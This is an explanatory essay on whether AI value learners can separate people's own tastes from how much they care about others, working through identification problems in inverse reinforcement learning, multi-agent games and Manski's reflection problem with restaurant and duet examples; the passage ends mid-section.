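# Can value learners tell what people want for themselves from how much they care about others?

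## What would a value learner have to separate?

A value learner is a system that uses people's behaviour to infer what they want, in order to predict what they will do or to help them. This inference is hard even when a person acts alone, and harder when other people are involved. People choose restaurants, holidays and working hours partly for themselves and partly to benefit others, or occasionally to spite them, but an observer sees only the choice. Economists have long studied how people weigh each other's interests, and machine-learning researchers have more recently begun to ask whether an algorithm can infer those weights from behaviour.

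Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, eat together every week and take turns picking Thai or Italian for both of them. An AI assistant records who picks and what they pick. Ann likes Thai somewhat better, but Bob much prefers Italian. Ann usually picks Italian on her turns, and the assistant has to explain her choices without knowing what either of them likes.

Write x_A for Ann's own gain from eating Thai rather than Italian, leaving aside anything she feels about Bob's dinner, and x_B for Bob's. A positive number means that the person prefers Thai, a negative one Italian. This is the person's self-regarding preference, which machine-learning papers call intrinsic reward. Ann's caring weight, λ_A, is how much she counts a gain of Bob's relative to an equal gain of her own: at λ_A = 0.5 she would give up as much as 5 units of her own enjoyment to bring Bob 10. When she picks for both of them,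 what drives her choice is her effective preference,

x_A + λ_A x_B.

Suppose x_A = 1, x_B = −2 and λ_A = 0.75. Ann's effective preference is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so she leans towards Italian although she herself would rather eat Thai.

### The altruism scale

Jack Sawyer proposed an "altruism scale" in 1966, on which a person's position is the weight they place on others' welfare relative to their own. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) adopts the scale and marks three values of this weight, λ. At λ = 0 a person ignores what happens to others, and at λ = 1 they count another's gain as much as their own. At λ = −1 they value a loss to the other person as highly as an equal gain to themselves. λ can also fall outside this range, as a parent may well count a child's gain as worth twice their own.

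If Ann and Bob each give the other's preference a weight of 1, both have the effective preference x_A + x_B, and it makes no difference who chooses. If each gives the other's preference a weight of −1, Ann's effective preference is x_A − x_B and Bob's is x_B − x_A, so whatever pleases one displeases the other by the same amount. Game theorists call the first case fully cooperative and the second zero-sum. Most real relationships fall between the two.

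The *Ring Measure of Social Values*, a psychological test with 24 scenarios, similarly distinguishes four orientations by what a person tries to maximise. Competitive people maximise their own outcome minus the other's (λ = −1), individualistic people their own outcome (λ = 0), and cooperative people the sum (λ = 1). Altruistic people maximise the other's outcome and give their own no weight, so no finite λ describes them.

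Economists reach the same idea by looking at how a person's utility responds to what others receive. Fehr and Schmidt (2005), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, call a person altruistic if their utility always rises as others receive more, spiteful if it always falls, and self-interested if it does not change. In the linear form, own gain plus λ times the other's gain, utility changes at the constant rate λ. Machine-learning researchers often use this form to give artificial agents a concern for others, so that they cooperate. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, for example, test agents that add to their own reward a weight times the others' average recent outcome. A value learner must instead infer the weight from behaviour. For larger groups, Villin and Dimitrakakis also apply λ to the others' average, so at a table of three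 Ann gives each companion's gain a weight of λ/2.

The linear form leaves out some well-documented motives. People who dislike inequality value another's gain when that person is behind them and resent it when that person is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt describe a model by Charness and Rabin that combines self-interest with concern for the total and for whoever is worst off. With both of its parameters at one half, a person values the other's gain at about 0.67 of their own when the other has less, and at 0.25 when the other has more. The linear form also leaves out reciprocity. Ann may pick Italian because Bob was kind enough to pick Thai last week, or she may hope that he will return the favour, which Fehr and Schmidt class as long-term self-interest. An observer who fits a single λ to her dinners would record both motives as caring.

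Experiments by Andreoni and Miller give some evidence on how much this matters. One person divided money between themselves and a stranger at varying exchange rates. According to Fehr and Schmidt, almost half of the participants gave away nothing significant, and about 20 percent behaved as if maximising a weighted sum of the two payoffs. A fixed λ fits both groups. The remaining 30 percent or so equalised the payoffs, which no fixed λ would lead them to do at every exchange rate. So the linear form describes perhaps seven people in ten in a very simple setting with anonymous partners. That makes it a reasonable place to start, though it may be less reliable for friends with a history.

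### Noisy choices and how to invert them

Ann does not pick her preferred option every time. She may be tired, or have misjudged how she feels about noodles tonight. The usual way to allow for this is the logit choice rule, under which the log-odds of picking Thai equal the effective preference multiplied by a noise parameter, β:

log [P(Thai) / P(Italian)] = β (x_A + λ_A x_B).

At β = 0, Ann chooses at random. The higher β is, the more reliably she picks what she prefers, and as β grows without limit, her chance of making a mistake approaches zero. With an effective preference of −0.5 and β = 2, the log-odds are −1 and she picks Thai 27 percent of the time. At β = 10, she picks it less than 1 percent of the time. The rule also makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. If Bob disliked Thai twice as much (x_B = −4), Ann's effective preference would be −2, and at β = 2 she would pick Thai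 only about 2 percent of the time.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that uses rules of this kind to infer a reward from behaviour. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes it as the dual of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer supplies a reward and the algorithm learns behaviour that earns it. Russell is interested in it because he thinks designers have very little chance of writing human objectives down completely and correctly, so machines should stay uncertain about them and learn from what people do. He also uses chess to show why the model has to include noise. A player who loses has made a move that led to a forced loss, and a machine that assumed perfect rationality might well conclude that the player wanted to lose. With a finite β, the machine can attribute the move to error.

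Another obstacle, besides noise, is that different rewards can produce the same behaviour. If Ann enjoyed both cuisines five units more, she would make the same choices, which is why x_A is the difference between her rewards for the two meals and not her reward for either. Her choices at dinners with Bob are also ambiguous because they can reflect both her own taste and her concern for him. If an algorithm designed for people who act alone were applied to these dinners, it would return −0.5 as her own reward for Thai over Italian, when that number is actually her effective preference.

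### Identified is not the same as precisely estimated

Suppose Ann's true rate of picking Thai is 27 percent and the assistant has watched her pick 20 times. The standard error on its estimate is about ten percentage points, and after 2,000 picks it would be about one point. More data makes the estimate more precise, but some quantities could remain unknown even with unlimited data. A quantity is identified if, given unlimited data and the stated assumptions, only one value fits the observed behaviour.

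Economists have distinguished the two since at least the 1940s. Koopmans (1949) divided the reasoning from observations to the parameters of economic behaviour into two steps, first inferring the probability distribution that generated the observations and then inferring the parameters from that distribution. He called the second step the "identification problem". In the restaurant case, the assistant gets the 27 percent figure by counting meals. Inferring x_A and λ_A from that figure is a separate step, and it can fail however many meals the assistant has counted.

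Dufour and Hsiao (2008) give about the simplest example of such a failure. A quantity varies around an average that equals μ1 − μ2. With enough observations, a statistician can estimate that average as precisely as they like. If it is −4, then μ1 and μ2 could be 0 and 4, 1 and 5, or 10 and 14, and no further observations will help to choose between these pairs. Outside information can. If the statistician knows that μ2 is three times μ1, the only solution is 2 and 6, though that answer is only as trustworthy as the assumption behind it. Dufour and Hsiao add that the spread of the observations can still be learned, so a failure of identification can affect some quantities in a model and not others. Ann's effective preference likewise combines several unknowns in one number, and her dinners with Bob do not provide enough information to separate them.

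### Why the mixture is not enough

The effective preference is all the assistant needs to predict more dinners with Bob, but it isn't enough when the company changes. Suppose Ann eats alone one evening and on another picks dinner for herself and Cara, a new acquaintance who mildly prefers Italian (x_C = −1). The table compares Ann's actual behaviour, at β = 2, with the forecasts of two assistants, each of which has half of the explanation for her choices.

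| Dinner | Ann actually picks Thai | Forecast from her effective preference with Bob | Forecast from x_A only |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Bob | 27% | 27% | 88% |
| Alone | 88% | 27% | 88% |
| With Cara | 62% | 27% | 88% |

When Ann eats alone, her preference depends only on x_A, not on Bob's tastes. An assistant that had mistaken her weekly habit for her own taste would book the wrong restaurant. When she eats with Cara, her effective preference becomes 1 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0.25. To compute this, the assistant needs separate estimates of x_A and λ_A, and some idea of what Cara likes.

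The forecast for Cara also assumes that Ann cares about Cara as much as she cares about Bob. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume throughout that a person's λ is a general social tendency that does not depend on whom they are with, though they note that this assumption could be relaxed. If Ann is devoted to Bob and barely knows Cara, her true rate of picking Thai with Cara will be closer to 88 percent than to 62 percent.

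The same confusion can undermine attempts to help. Villin and Dimitrakakis simulated a shared kitchen in which an AI partner was meant to show a chosen degree of altruism towards a chef. When the partner used a rival method that had failed to separate the chefs' own rewards from their attitudes to one another, raising its altruism did not help the chef and sometimes made things worse.

### Does Ann know what Bob likes?

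The formula x_A + λ_A x_B contains Bob's actual taste, so it describes Ann's choices only if she knows that taste. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that people know each other's rewards, which they consider reasonable among people who are familiar with one another. If Ann didn't know Bob's taste, her picks would shift from week to week as she learned about it, even though her own tastes and how much she cared about him had not changed.

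Mohamed and colleagues start from the opposite premise, that people see what others do and what happens to them, but not how rewarding it is for them, and infer this from their own experience. Each artificial agent in their study learns a model of its own reward and applies it to the situations in which it observes the others. This can recover the others' rewards if everyone has the same tastes, but if tastes differ, the agent learns only how rewarding the other's situation would have been for itself.

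Suppose Ann judges Bob in this way. She likes Thai by one unit and assumes Bob does too, so her effective preference becomes 1 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75. At β = 2 she now picks Thai 97 percent of the time. She means well, but Bob would much rather have Italian. Suppose also that the assistant knows β and both people's true tastes, which is more than it would normally know, and assumes that Ann knows them too. It solves 1 − 2λ_A = 1.75, gets λ_A = −0.375, and wrongly concludes that Ann is mildly spiteful toward Bob.

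The mistake should shrink as Ann gets to know Bob, so the assumption is weakest for new acquaintances. This is a problem because one of the main reasons to separate x_A from λ_A is to predict what Ann will do with someone new.

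## Why is watching one group not enough?

Take Ann and Bob again, but give them new tastes. Suppose the assistant has watched them for so long that it knows their habits exactly. When Ann picks for the pair, her log-odds for Thai are 3.5, and when Bob picks, his are 1.6. That means Ann picks Thai 97 percent of the time and Bob 83 percent. Suppose also that the noise parameter β is 1 and the assistant knows it, so that the log-odds equal the effective preferences:

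x_A + λ_A x_B = 3.5

x_B + λ_B x_A = 1.6

The assistant has two equations for four unknowns. The table lists four of the many solutions and what each implies about Ann when she eats alone. In the last column, the Italian restaurant has sent her a voucher that she values at 4 units.

| Explanation | x_A | λ_A | x_B | λ_B | Ann alone picks Thai | Alone, with the voucher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
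| Both are selfish | 3.5 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 97% | 38% |
| Each cares mildly about the other | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 95% | 27% |
| Ann is nearly indifferent to the food but devoted to Bob | 0.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 57% | 2% |
| Ann is spiteful | 5.1 | −1 | 1.6 | 0 | 99% | 75% |

Every row fits exactly. In the third, Ann's effective preference is 0.3 + 2 × 1.6 = 3.5. Three of the rows also give similar forecasts of what Ann eats alone, because when someone already picks Thai 95 percent of the time, a much stronger taste for it can add only a few percentage points. With the voucher, the forecasts range from 2 to 75 percent.

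### Any caring weights will do

Solving the two equations for the tastes gives

x_A = (3.5 − 1.6 λ_A) / (1 − λ_A λ_B)

x_B = (1.6 − 3.5 λ_B) / (1 − λ_A λ_B).

So for any two caring weights whose product is not 1, the formulas give tastes that fit the observed choices. At λ_A = λ_B = 0.9, Ann's taste for Thai is about 10.8 and Bob's is about −8.2, which means Bob much prefers Italian even though he picks Thai five times out of six. At λ_A = 3 and λ_B = 0, Ann is the one who prefers Italian, with x_A = −1.3. The dinner choices therefore don't determine even which cuisine each of them prefers.

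Such tastes may be far-fetched, but the assistant can't learn that from the dinners alone. If it assumes that Bob is selfish and that Ann's weight lies between −1 and 1, it can conclude that x_A lies between 1.9 and 5.1. That range is useful, but it depends on both assumptions.

Watching more of the same dinners does not help, because any given meal is equally likely under all four explanations. If the assistant started out thinking the selfish explanation was twice as likely as the devoted one, it should still think so after a million dinners.

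Adding more cuisines doesn't help either. If an Indian restaurant opens, the assistant can measure two more log-odds, Ann's and Bob's for Indian over Italian, but it also has two more tastes to learn. Each new cuisine adds as many unknowns as equations, so the assistant is always two equations short because of the two caring weights.

### Even a lone diner's reward is not unique

So far we have treated each dinner as a separate choice. Many choices also affect what a person can do next, which creates a further ambiguity unrelated to caring about others. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) came across it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, while studying how to design rewards rather than infer them. Designers often give a learning program extra rewards during training to guide it towards its goal, but some of these change what the program ends up doing. The three researchers asked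 which extra rewards can be added without causing such a change.

Their answer starts by assigning an arbitrary number Φ, called a potential, to every situation. For a move from situation s to situation s′, the safe bonus is

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, the discount factor, is how much a reward one step later counts relative to a reward now. Adding this bonus never changes which behaviour is best, because whatever a person gains on entering a situation they give back on leaving it. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the rewards, any other change can alter the best behaviour unless one assumes something more about the environment.

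This is a problem for a value learner, because it cannot detect a change that leaves behaviour the same. Suppose Ann is alone for the evening and can either cook at home or walk into town and eat there. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 4 in town and 0 everywhere else.

| Step | Original reward | Reward with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Cook at home | 2 | 2 |
| Walk into town | −1 | 2.6 |
| Eat Thai in town | 4 | 0 |
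| Eat Italian in town | 3 | −1 |

With the original rewards, walking in for Thai is worth −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6, which beats cooking by 0.6. With the bonus, it is worth 2.6 + 0.9 × 0, which is also 2.6. In town, Thai beats Italian by 1 in both columns. Ann therefore behaves the same way in both, but with the original rewards she puts up with the walk to get a good dinner, while with the bonus she loves the walk and gets nothing from the Thai food.

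The difference can matter when circumstances change. Suppose a bridge closes, so that setting out means a wasted walk and no dinner. With the original rewards, Ann stays at home, since 2 is better than −1. An assistant that had settled on the second column and attributed the 2.6 to setting out rather than to arriving would expect her to go. Nothing Ann did before the bridge closed could have corrected that expectation.

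This ambiguity remains even when people's choices are noisy and the learner knows how much they care about each other. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that a learner that watches one group in a noisy equilibrium, and already knows everyone's caring weight, can recover the self-regarding preferences only up to a bonus of this kind. Their version of the formula averages Φ(s′) over the others' choices, because the next situation depends partly on what the others do. With single dinners, knowing λ_A and λ_B would be enough to solve for both tastes, but a learner that watches one group over time has to deal with unknown potentials as well as unknown caring weights.

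### Different games, same play

Ann and Bob take turns, so neither has to guess what the other will do. When people act at the same time, what each gets depends on both choices, and a learner has to infer a table of payoffs for each person. The usual starting point is a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. In *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Freihaut and Ramponi (2024) study the feasible reward set, which contains every set of payoffs under which the observed behaviour is an equilibrium.

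Freihaut and Ramponi's running example is the stag hunt. Two hunters each go after a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare, which either can catch alone. If a learner sees both hunt stag, it can conclude that neither would gain by switching to hare while the other hunts stag. That gives it two inequalities for eight payoffs, and no information about what either hunter would prefer if the other went for a hare. Freihaut and Ramponi give two payoff tables that fit these inequalities but are not stag hunts. In one, stag is better whatever the other hunter does, so the hunters have no coordination problem. In the other, it is also an equilibrium for one to hunt stag at a loss while the other takes a hare, and if both go for hares they each lose 10.

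An artificial agent trained on the wrong payoff table may play badly in the real game. The later, published version constructs a game in which a learner recovers payoffs that fit the observed play, but an agent trained on them settles into a different equilibrium. In the real game, a player at that equilibrium could gain an amount of order 1/(1 − γ) by deviating, which is roughly ten rounds' worth of reward at γ = 0.9. This is a worst case built for the proof, but the game has only four situations and two actions.

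The uncertainty can extend to whether people are cooperating at all. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, point out that a game in which every payoff is zero fits any equilibrium, since people who don't care about the outcome have no reason to change what they do. They also note that the zero-sum games that fit some observed play are only some of the games that fit it. Those games can differ widely. For example, Ann and Bob each visit one of two cafés on Saturdays, without consulting each other, and each goes to either café half the time. Ann gains 1 if they meet, and Bob has no stake of his own in meeting. If λ_B = 1, Bob wants to meet as much as she does, and the game is fully cooperative. If λ_B = −1, he wants to avoid her, and the game is zero-sum. In both games, as long as one of them chooses at random, the other has no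 reason to favour either café. An observer therefore can't tell from their visits whether Bob wants to meet Ann or avoid her.

### What noise adds

If nobody takes an option in a Nash equilibrium, the learner can infer only that it is no better than the options people take, not how much worse it is. For example, if a hunter never goes for hare, stag's payoff is at least as high as hare's, but if he goes for hare once in a million hunts, the two payoffs must be equal, or he would never choose hare. No realistic sample can distinguish "never" from "once in a million", and Barbara and colleagues prove that in such cases no finite number of observations can guarantee an accurate estimate of the feasible set. When they assume a minimum probability for every option that players use, the number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes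 about four times the data.

Under the logit rule, people sometimes take every option, so we can use their log-odds to replace these inequalities with equations. A group is in a quantal response equilibrium when everyone responds to everyone else in this way, choosing with some noise but tending to favour options with higher payoffs. Machine-learning papers call this entropy regularisation, because it is equivalent to giving each player a small reward for being unpredictable.

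Freihaut and Ramponi give an example of a stag hunt in which both hunters have the same payoff table. One hunts stag 78 percent of the time and the other, who is less noisy, 89 percent. From these rates and the two noise parameters, a learner can infer that hunting stag is better by 3 when the partner hunts stag, and that hunting hare is better by 1 when the partner hunts hare. That rules out both of the misleading tables above. But the learner still can't determine the four payoffs. It can't tell how much a hunter benefits when the partner hunts stag, because a hunter never chooses between the partner's actions. This is a problem for measuring concern for others, because a caring person would take into account how their choice affects the other person.

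With noisy choices, a zero-sum game has only one equilibrium for given payoffs, but other games can have several. Freihaut and Ramponi make the single-equilibrium claim for games in general, as do Villin and Dimitrakakis. In the café game with λ_B = 1, choosing at random is the only equilibrium at β = 1. At β = 4 there are two more, in which both people go to the same café about 98 percent of the time. The equations for the payoffs still hold, since they describe whichever equilibrium people are in. But anyone using those payoffs to make a forecast would have to guess which café the pair had settled on.

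### Buying identification with assumptions

When play is noisy and Ann has m options and Bob has n, their choices supply m + n − 2 equations, too few to determine their payoffs. With five options each, there are 8 equations for 50 payoffs, 25 for each person.

Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, reduce the unknowns in two steps. First, they assume that the game is zero-sum, so Bob's payoffs are the negatives of Ann's and only 25 unknown payoffs remain. Then they treat each payoff as a weighted sum of known features, such as price or distance, with d unknown weights. They prove that, when β is known, the weights are unique if and only if the equations contain d independent pieces of information (a rank condition). In the five-by-five game, this allows at most eight weights. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, keep the zero-sum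 assumption but let β be unknown and fix the overall size of the weights instead.

These assumptions are sensible for poker or for rivals competing for a fixed market. For friends at dinner, assuming a zero-sum game means setting both caring weights to −1, which fixes the answer before the assistant has looked at any data. The assistant can sometimes detect the mistake from the data. If Ann and Bob were perfect rivals, their log-odds would add up to zero, but theirs are 3.5 and 1.6. If Bob's had been −3.5, though, the assistant could not have told a pair of rivals from two selfish people with opposite tastes.

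For one of their results, Freihaut and Ramponi replace the zero-sum assumption with the assumption that each player's reward is the sum of a part that depends on their own action and a part that depends on the other's. Observations from two environments can then determine the reward up to a constant, again under a rank condition. But none of these methods was designed to separate taste from caring. Applied to Ann's dinners, even a perfect method would return her effective preference, the 3.5 that the assistant started with.

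### Variety instead of volume

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, set a learner an easier task. In their games, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it, with some noise. The leader doesn't have to learn the follower's exact reward, only enough about it to choose a good strategy. Even so, they construct games in which a learner that sees the follower respond to a single fixed strategy cannot guarantee a better than even chance of coming within a certain margin of the best strategy. The margin doesn't shrink as the learner sees more responses.

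Their remedy is for the leader to vary its strategy, choosing the variations that will be most informative. They tested this in a simulation in which rangers patrol a wildlife reserve and a poacher responds. Rangers that chose their patrols this way did about as well as or better than every alternative, including some that had the advantage of watching equilibrium play.

When it is Ann's turn, she decides for both of them, so under the model her log-odds stay at 3.5 however often Bob picks Thai on his own turns. Persuading Bob to change his habits would therefore teach the assistant nothing about her. To learn more, the assistant needs to see her weigh different people's dinners against her own, for instance after a third person joins the circle.

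## What is the reflection problem, and does solving it reveal caring?

Economists who study schools, neighbourhoods and workplaces usually have data on many groups, not just one pair. They use it to look for peer effects, which are changes that a group's behaviour or characteristics cause in one member's behaviour. A value learner can't reliably infer caring from peer effects. These effects are hard to establish, and although a person who adjusts to what her friends do seems to take them into account, people can respond strongly to each other without caring about each other at all.

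### Three reasons why group members behave alike

In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991), the economist Charles Manski asked what researchers can learn from data on how people in groups behave. The journal version, published in 1993, is still the usual reference on the subject.

People in the same group tend to behave alike, and there are three broad explanations. They may respond to what the others do, which Manski calls an endogenous effect. They may respond to what the others are like, regardless of how the others behave, which is an exogenous or contextual effect. Or the group may have no influence, and its members behave alike because they face the same circumstances or because similar people end up together. Economists call these correlated effects.

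All three could explain why teenagers from poor neighbourhoods are less likely to finish high school, an example from *Identification of Social Interactions* (Blume, Durlauf and colleagues, 2010). A teenager may drop out because classmates do. The adults nearby may earn little for the education they have, which makes finishing school look pointless. Or the local schools may be bad, and parents may have less to spend on their children's education.

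Manski compares the researcher to someone who watches a person and their mirror image move together. However long the observer watches, they can't tell which one causes the other to move unless they also know some optics.

### Solving for the group average

Suppose an assistant serves the staff of many large offices. It records how many times a month each person eats out, y, and a questionnaire tells it how much each person enjoys restaurants, z, on a scale from 0 to 10. In the simplest version of Manski's model, a person's expected number of meals out is

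y = k + b m + c z.

Here m is the average number of meals out in the person's office, c is the effect of their own enthusiasm, and k is a constant. b is the peer effect (Manski's β, which is unrelated to the noise parameter).

The office average is not an outside influence, because the people who make it up all follow the same rule. Averaging both sides over an office, with z̄ for its average enthusiasm, gives

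m = k + b m + c z̄.

As long as b is not 1, this has one solution:

m = (k + c z̄) / (1 − b).

Putting that back into the first equation gives

y = k / (1 − b) + [b c / (1 − b)] z̄ + c z.

The equation now contains Ann's own enthusiasm and her office's average enthusiasm, z̄, but not her colleagues' behaviour. The assistant can therefore learn about b only from how people's meals vary with z̄.

Let k = 0, b = 0.5 and c = 1. In the North office, average enthusiasm is 4 and people eat out an average of 8 times a month. In the South office, the averages are 6 and 12. Ann's enthusiasm is 5, so she would eat out 9 times a month in North and 11 times in South. If the assistant assumes that colleagues matter only through their behaviour, it can infer b and c from the data. Comparing people within an office gives c = 1. Comparing equally enthusiastic people across offices shows one extra meal out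 a month for each additional point of average enthusiasm, z̄, so b / (1 − b) = 1 and b = 0.5.

### Where the calculation breaks down

Manski proves that this calculation fails if the variable that defines the groups and the variables that drive behaviour are related too closely or not at all.

Suppose first that everyone in an office is equally enthusiastic, so the assistant can work out each person's z from their office. Then z̄ = z and the formula simplifies to (k + c z) / (1 − b). Everyone in North scores 4 and eats out 8 times, while everyone in South scores 6 and eats out 12 times. Meals are twice enthusiasm, which fits b = 0.5 with c = 1, b = 0 with c = 2, or b = 0.75 with c = 0.5. Any other value of b below 1 also fits, with a matching c.

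The dependence can also run the other way. Suppose how often people eat out depends directly on their age and also on how often others their age eat out. Thirty-year-olds who eat out a lot may be following other thirty-year-olds, or they may be doing what they would have done anyway. If all other influences have the same average at every age, the assistant can recover only the ratio of age's direct effect to 1 − b.

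At the other extreme, enthusiasm may be unrelated to the office, so that every office averages 5. Average behaviour is then 10 meals everywhere, and a person with enthusiasm z eats out 5 + z times. That fits both b = 0.5 with k = 0 and b = 0 with k = 5. The assistant can still learn c, because people within each office differ in enthusiasm, but it can't separate b from k, because average behaviour is the same in every office.

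So the offices must differ in average enthusiasm, and people within them must differ too. In the favourable case, Manski writes, the two sets of variables are "moderately related".

The difficulty remains even without the straight-line formula. If enthusiasm is distributed identically in every office and each office has only one possible equilibrium, all the offices behave alike on average, whatever the shape of the peer effect. Several possible equilibria would help, because two offices with the same tastes could then settle into different habits, which the assistant could compare.

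### Behaviour or characteristics?

Even with the right variation, the assistant got b = 0.5 only by assuming that colleagues' enthusiasm has no direct effect on Ann. Perhaps restaurant lovers talk about food all day, and this makes her want to go out however often they go themselves. Adding a term d z̄ for this and repeating the steps gives

y = k / (1 − b) + [(b c + d) / (1 − b)] z̄ + c z.

The data determine c and the number in square brackets, which is 1 in the example. That number is the same whether Ann responds only to what her colleagues do (b = 0.5, d = 0), only to what they are like (b = 0, d = 1), or to both (b = 0.25, d = 0.5). The two effects can even cancel. If b = 0.5 and d = −0.5, the number is zero, and Ann eats out equally often in both offices although her colleagues influence her in both ways. *Peer Effects in Networks* (Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin, 2019) treats such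 exact cancellation as a knife-edge case, which seems right, but partial cancellation could still hide much of a peer effect.

Shared circumstances are a third possible explanation. The South office may be on a street full of good restaurants, and people who love restaurants may be keener to work there. If the location adds 6 meals a month in South and 4 in North, Ann could eat her 11 and 9 meals without any influence from colleagues.

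One way to separate behaviour from characteristics is to find a variable that affects a person's own behaviour but doesn't directly affect anyone else's. Blume and colleagues show that the linear model needs at least one such variable. Food allergies might qualify. Ann's own allergies affect how often she eats out, and her colleagues' allergies plausibly affect her only by changing how often they eat out. The meal counts cannot test that assumption.

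Researchers have since found other useful information, including random assignment to groups and data on friendships. In *Linear Social Interactions Models*, Blume, Brock and colleagues (2013) conclude that linear models are usually identified when the researcher knows who interacts with whom. In *Peer effect analysis with latent processes*, Starck (2026) accepts this but warns that the estimates can be very sensitive to measurement error. Bramoullé and colleagues explain one reason. If the questionnaire measures enthusiasm imprecisely, many of the errors cancel in the office average. When people work with others like themselves, that average may predict Ann's behaviour partly because it measures Ann's own taste well, and a researcher could mistake this for her colleagues' influence.

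### Whose behaviour, and when?

So far the assistant has known that Ann's office is the group that matters. Manski shows that without that knowledge, it cannot work out from behaviour alone who influences whom, or whether anyone does. In his example, a researcher knows each student's ability and ethnicity. If the researcher assumes that students compare themselves with others of the same ability and ethnicity, and that ability may also affect achievement directly, the data will fit the claim that achievement mirrors the group's achievement and ability has no effect of its own. If the researcher instead assumes that students compare themselves with everyone of their ethnicity, and that both ability and ethnicity may affect achievement directly, the same data will fit the claim that the group has no influence. Manski adds that empirical studies never asked whether people observe the behaviour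 of their supposed group, though Ann, for example, can't imitate how her colleagues spend their evenings if she knows nothing about it.

Timing can help, because what Ann does now cannot have influenced what her colleagues did last month. If people respond to last month's average and behavior in the office has not yet stabilized, the sequence of changes carries extra information, but the researcher has to know the delay to use it. Manski found studies that assumed no delay, a delay of a few years or a delay of a generation, typically with no evidence for the choice.

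Starck's method is for irreversible decisions, such as vaccination, where each person acts once and can influence only those who have not yet acted. With rich enough data, knowing the order in which people act can then separate influence from the other explanations. The order does not help within a single group whose members are all alike and all connected to one another, because positive peer effects there look the same as a stronger initial tendency to take part.

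### A peer effect is not a caring weight

Even if the assistant overcomes all of this and measures b exactly, it still has to find out why Ann responds. Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, distinguishes three channels through which one person's actions affect another's choices. The actions can change what is possible, as when a restaurant fills up. They can change expectations, as when Ann sees the crowd and infers that the food is good. Or they can change preferences, as when she wants to do what her colleagues do. A completely selfish person could respond through any of these channels. Manski also distinguishes preferences that depend on another person's actions from preferences that depend on that person's preferences. A caring weight is of the second kind, because it makes Ann's preferences depend on Bob's.

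To see how the two combine, suppose Ann and Bob are learning a duet and each practises alone at home. Ann practises a_A hours a week and Bob a_B hours. Ann's own payoff, leaving aside any concern for Bob, is

x_A a_A − a_A² / 2 + φ a_A a_B.

The first term is her enjoyment of practising for its own sake, and the second is the increasing difficulty of finding the time. The third is the benefit of playing with a well-prepared partner, which makes each hour of her own practice more worthwhile. Economists call this complementarity, and φ measures its strength. Bob's payoff has the same form.

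If Ann is selfish, she practises until another minute would no longer raise her own payoff. Setting the derivative with respect to a_A to zero gives

a_A = x_A + φ a_B.

If she has a caring weight λ_A, she maximises her own payoff plus λ_A times Bob's. Her practice enters Bob's payoff only through φ a_A a_B, so the condition gains one term, λ_A φ a_B, and her choice becomes

a_A = x_A + φ (1 + λ_A) a_B.

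Suppose Bob's workload changes for reasons that have nothing to do with Ann, and the assistant finds that she practises 0.3 hours more for every extra hour he practises. This is a genuine peer effect, but a slope of 0.3 fits φ = 0.3 with no caring, φ = 0.2 with λ_A = 0.5, or φ = 0.15 with λ_A = 1. It also fits φ = 0.6 with λ_A = −0.5, in which case Ann is spiteful but the duet matters a great deal to her. The constant x_A is the same in every case, so her overall level of practice doesn't distinguish these cases either.

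We can tell these explanations apart if Ann swaps Bob for a pianist she doesn't care about and the duet works in the same way. Her slope will stay at 0.3 if she was selfish all along and fall to 0.2 if her caring weight for Bob was 0.5.

Measuring Bob's response as well helps only a little. If his slope is 0.2 and φ is the same for both, then 1 + λ_A must be 1.5 times 1 + λ_B. Bob could be selfish and Ann have a weight of 0.5, or they could have weights of 0.2 and 0.8. And φ need not be the same for both, since Bob may suffer more from an unprepared partner than Ann does. With separate values, the two slopes are

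φ_A + λ_A φ_B = 0.3

φ_B + λ_B φ_A = 0.2.

These equations have the same form as those for the restaurant choices, with two measurements and four unknowns. Even after solving the reflection problem, the assistant has the same difficulty it had with Ann's dinners.

Caring does not always make people more alike, either. If Ann and Bob share the housework, an hour of his may make an hour of hers less useful, so φ is negative. At φ = −0.2, a selfish Ann cuts back by 0.2 hours when Bob does an extra hour. If she cares about him, with λ_A = 0.5, she cuts back by 0.3 hours, because her work is now less valuable to him as well.

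### Caring without a peer effect

Now suppose Ann cleans the kitchen they share, and each hour of her cleaning is worth g to Bob however much he cleans himself. Her own payoff is x_A a_A − a_A² / 2 plus g for each hour that Bob cleans. If she is selfish she cleans for x_A hours, and if she cares about Bob she cleans for

a_A = x_A + λ_A g.

Bob's cleaning does not appear in the formula, so Ann does the same amount whatever he does. With x_A = 1, g = 2 and λ_A = 0.5, she cleans for two hours a week, one of them entirely for Bob's sake. A researcher looking for peer effects would correctly report none, but a value learner would be badly wrong to infer from this that Ann doesn't care about Bob. The two hours also fit a selfish Ann who likes a clean kitchen, with x_A = 2.

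Watching Bob would not reveal g, because he never chooses how much Ann cleans, just as the hunters in the stag hunt never chose between their partner's actions. Bramoullé and colleagues make the general point that adding any function of what others do to a person's payoff leaves that person's best choice unchanged, so no record of that person's choices can reveal the function.

### Conformity or complementarity?

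There is another selfish reason for Ann to practise more when Bob does. She may simply dislike being out of step with him. Write κ for the strength of this motive, and replace the complementarity term in her payoff with a penalty, −κ (a_A − a_B)² / 2. Without any caring, her best choice is

a_A = (x_A + κ a_B) / (1 + κ).

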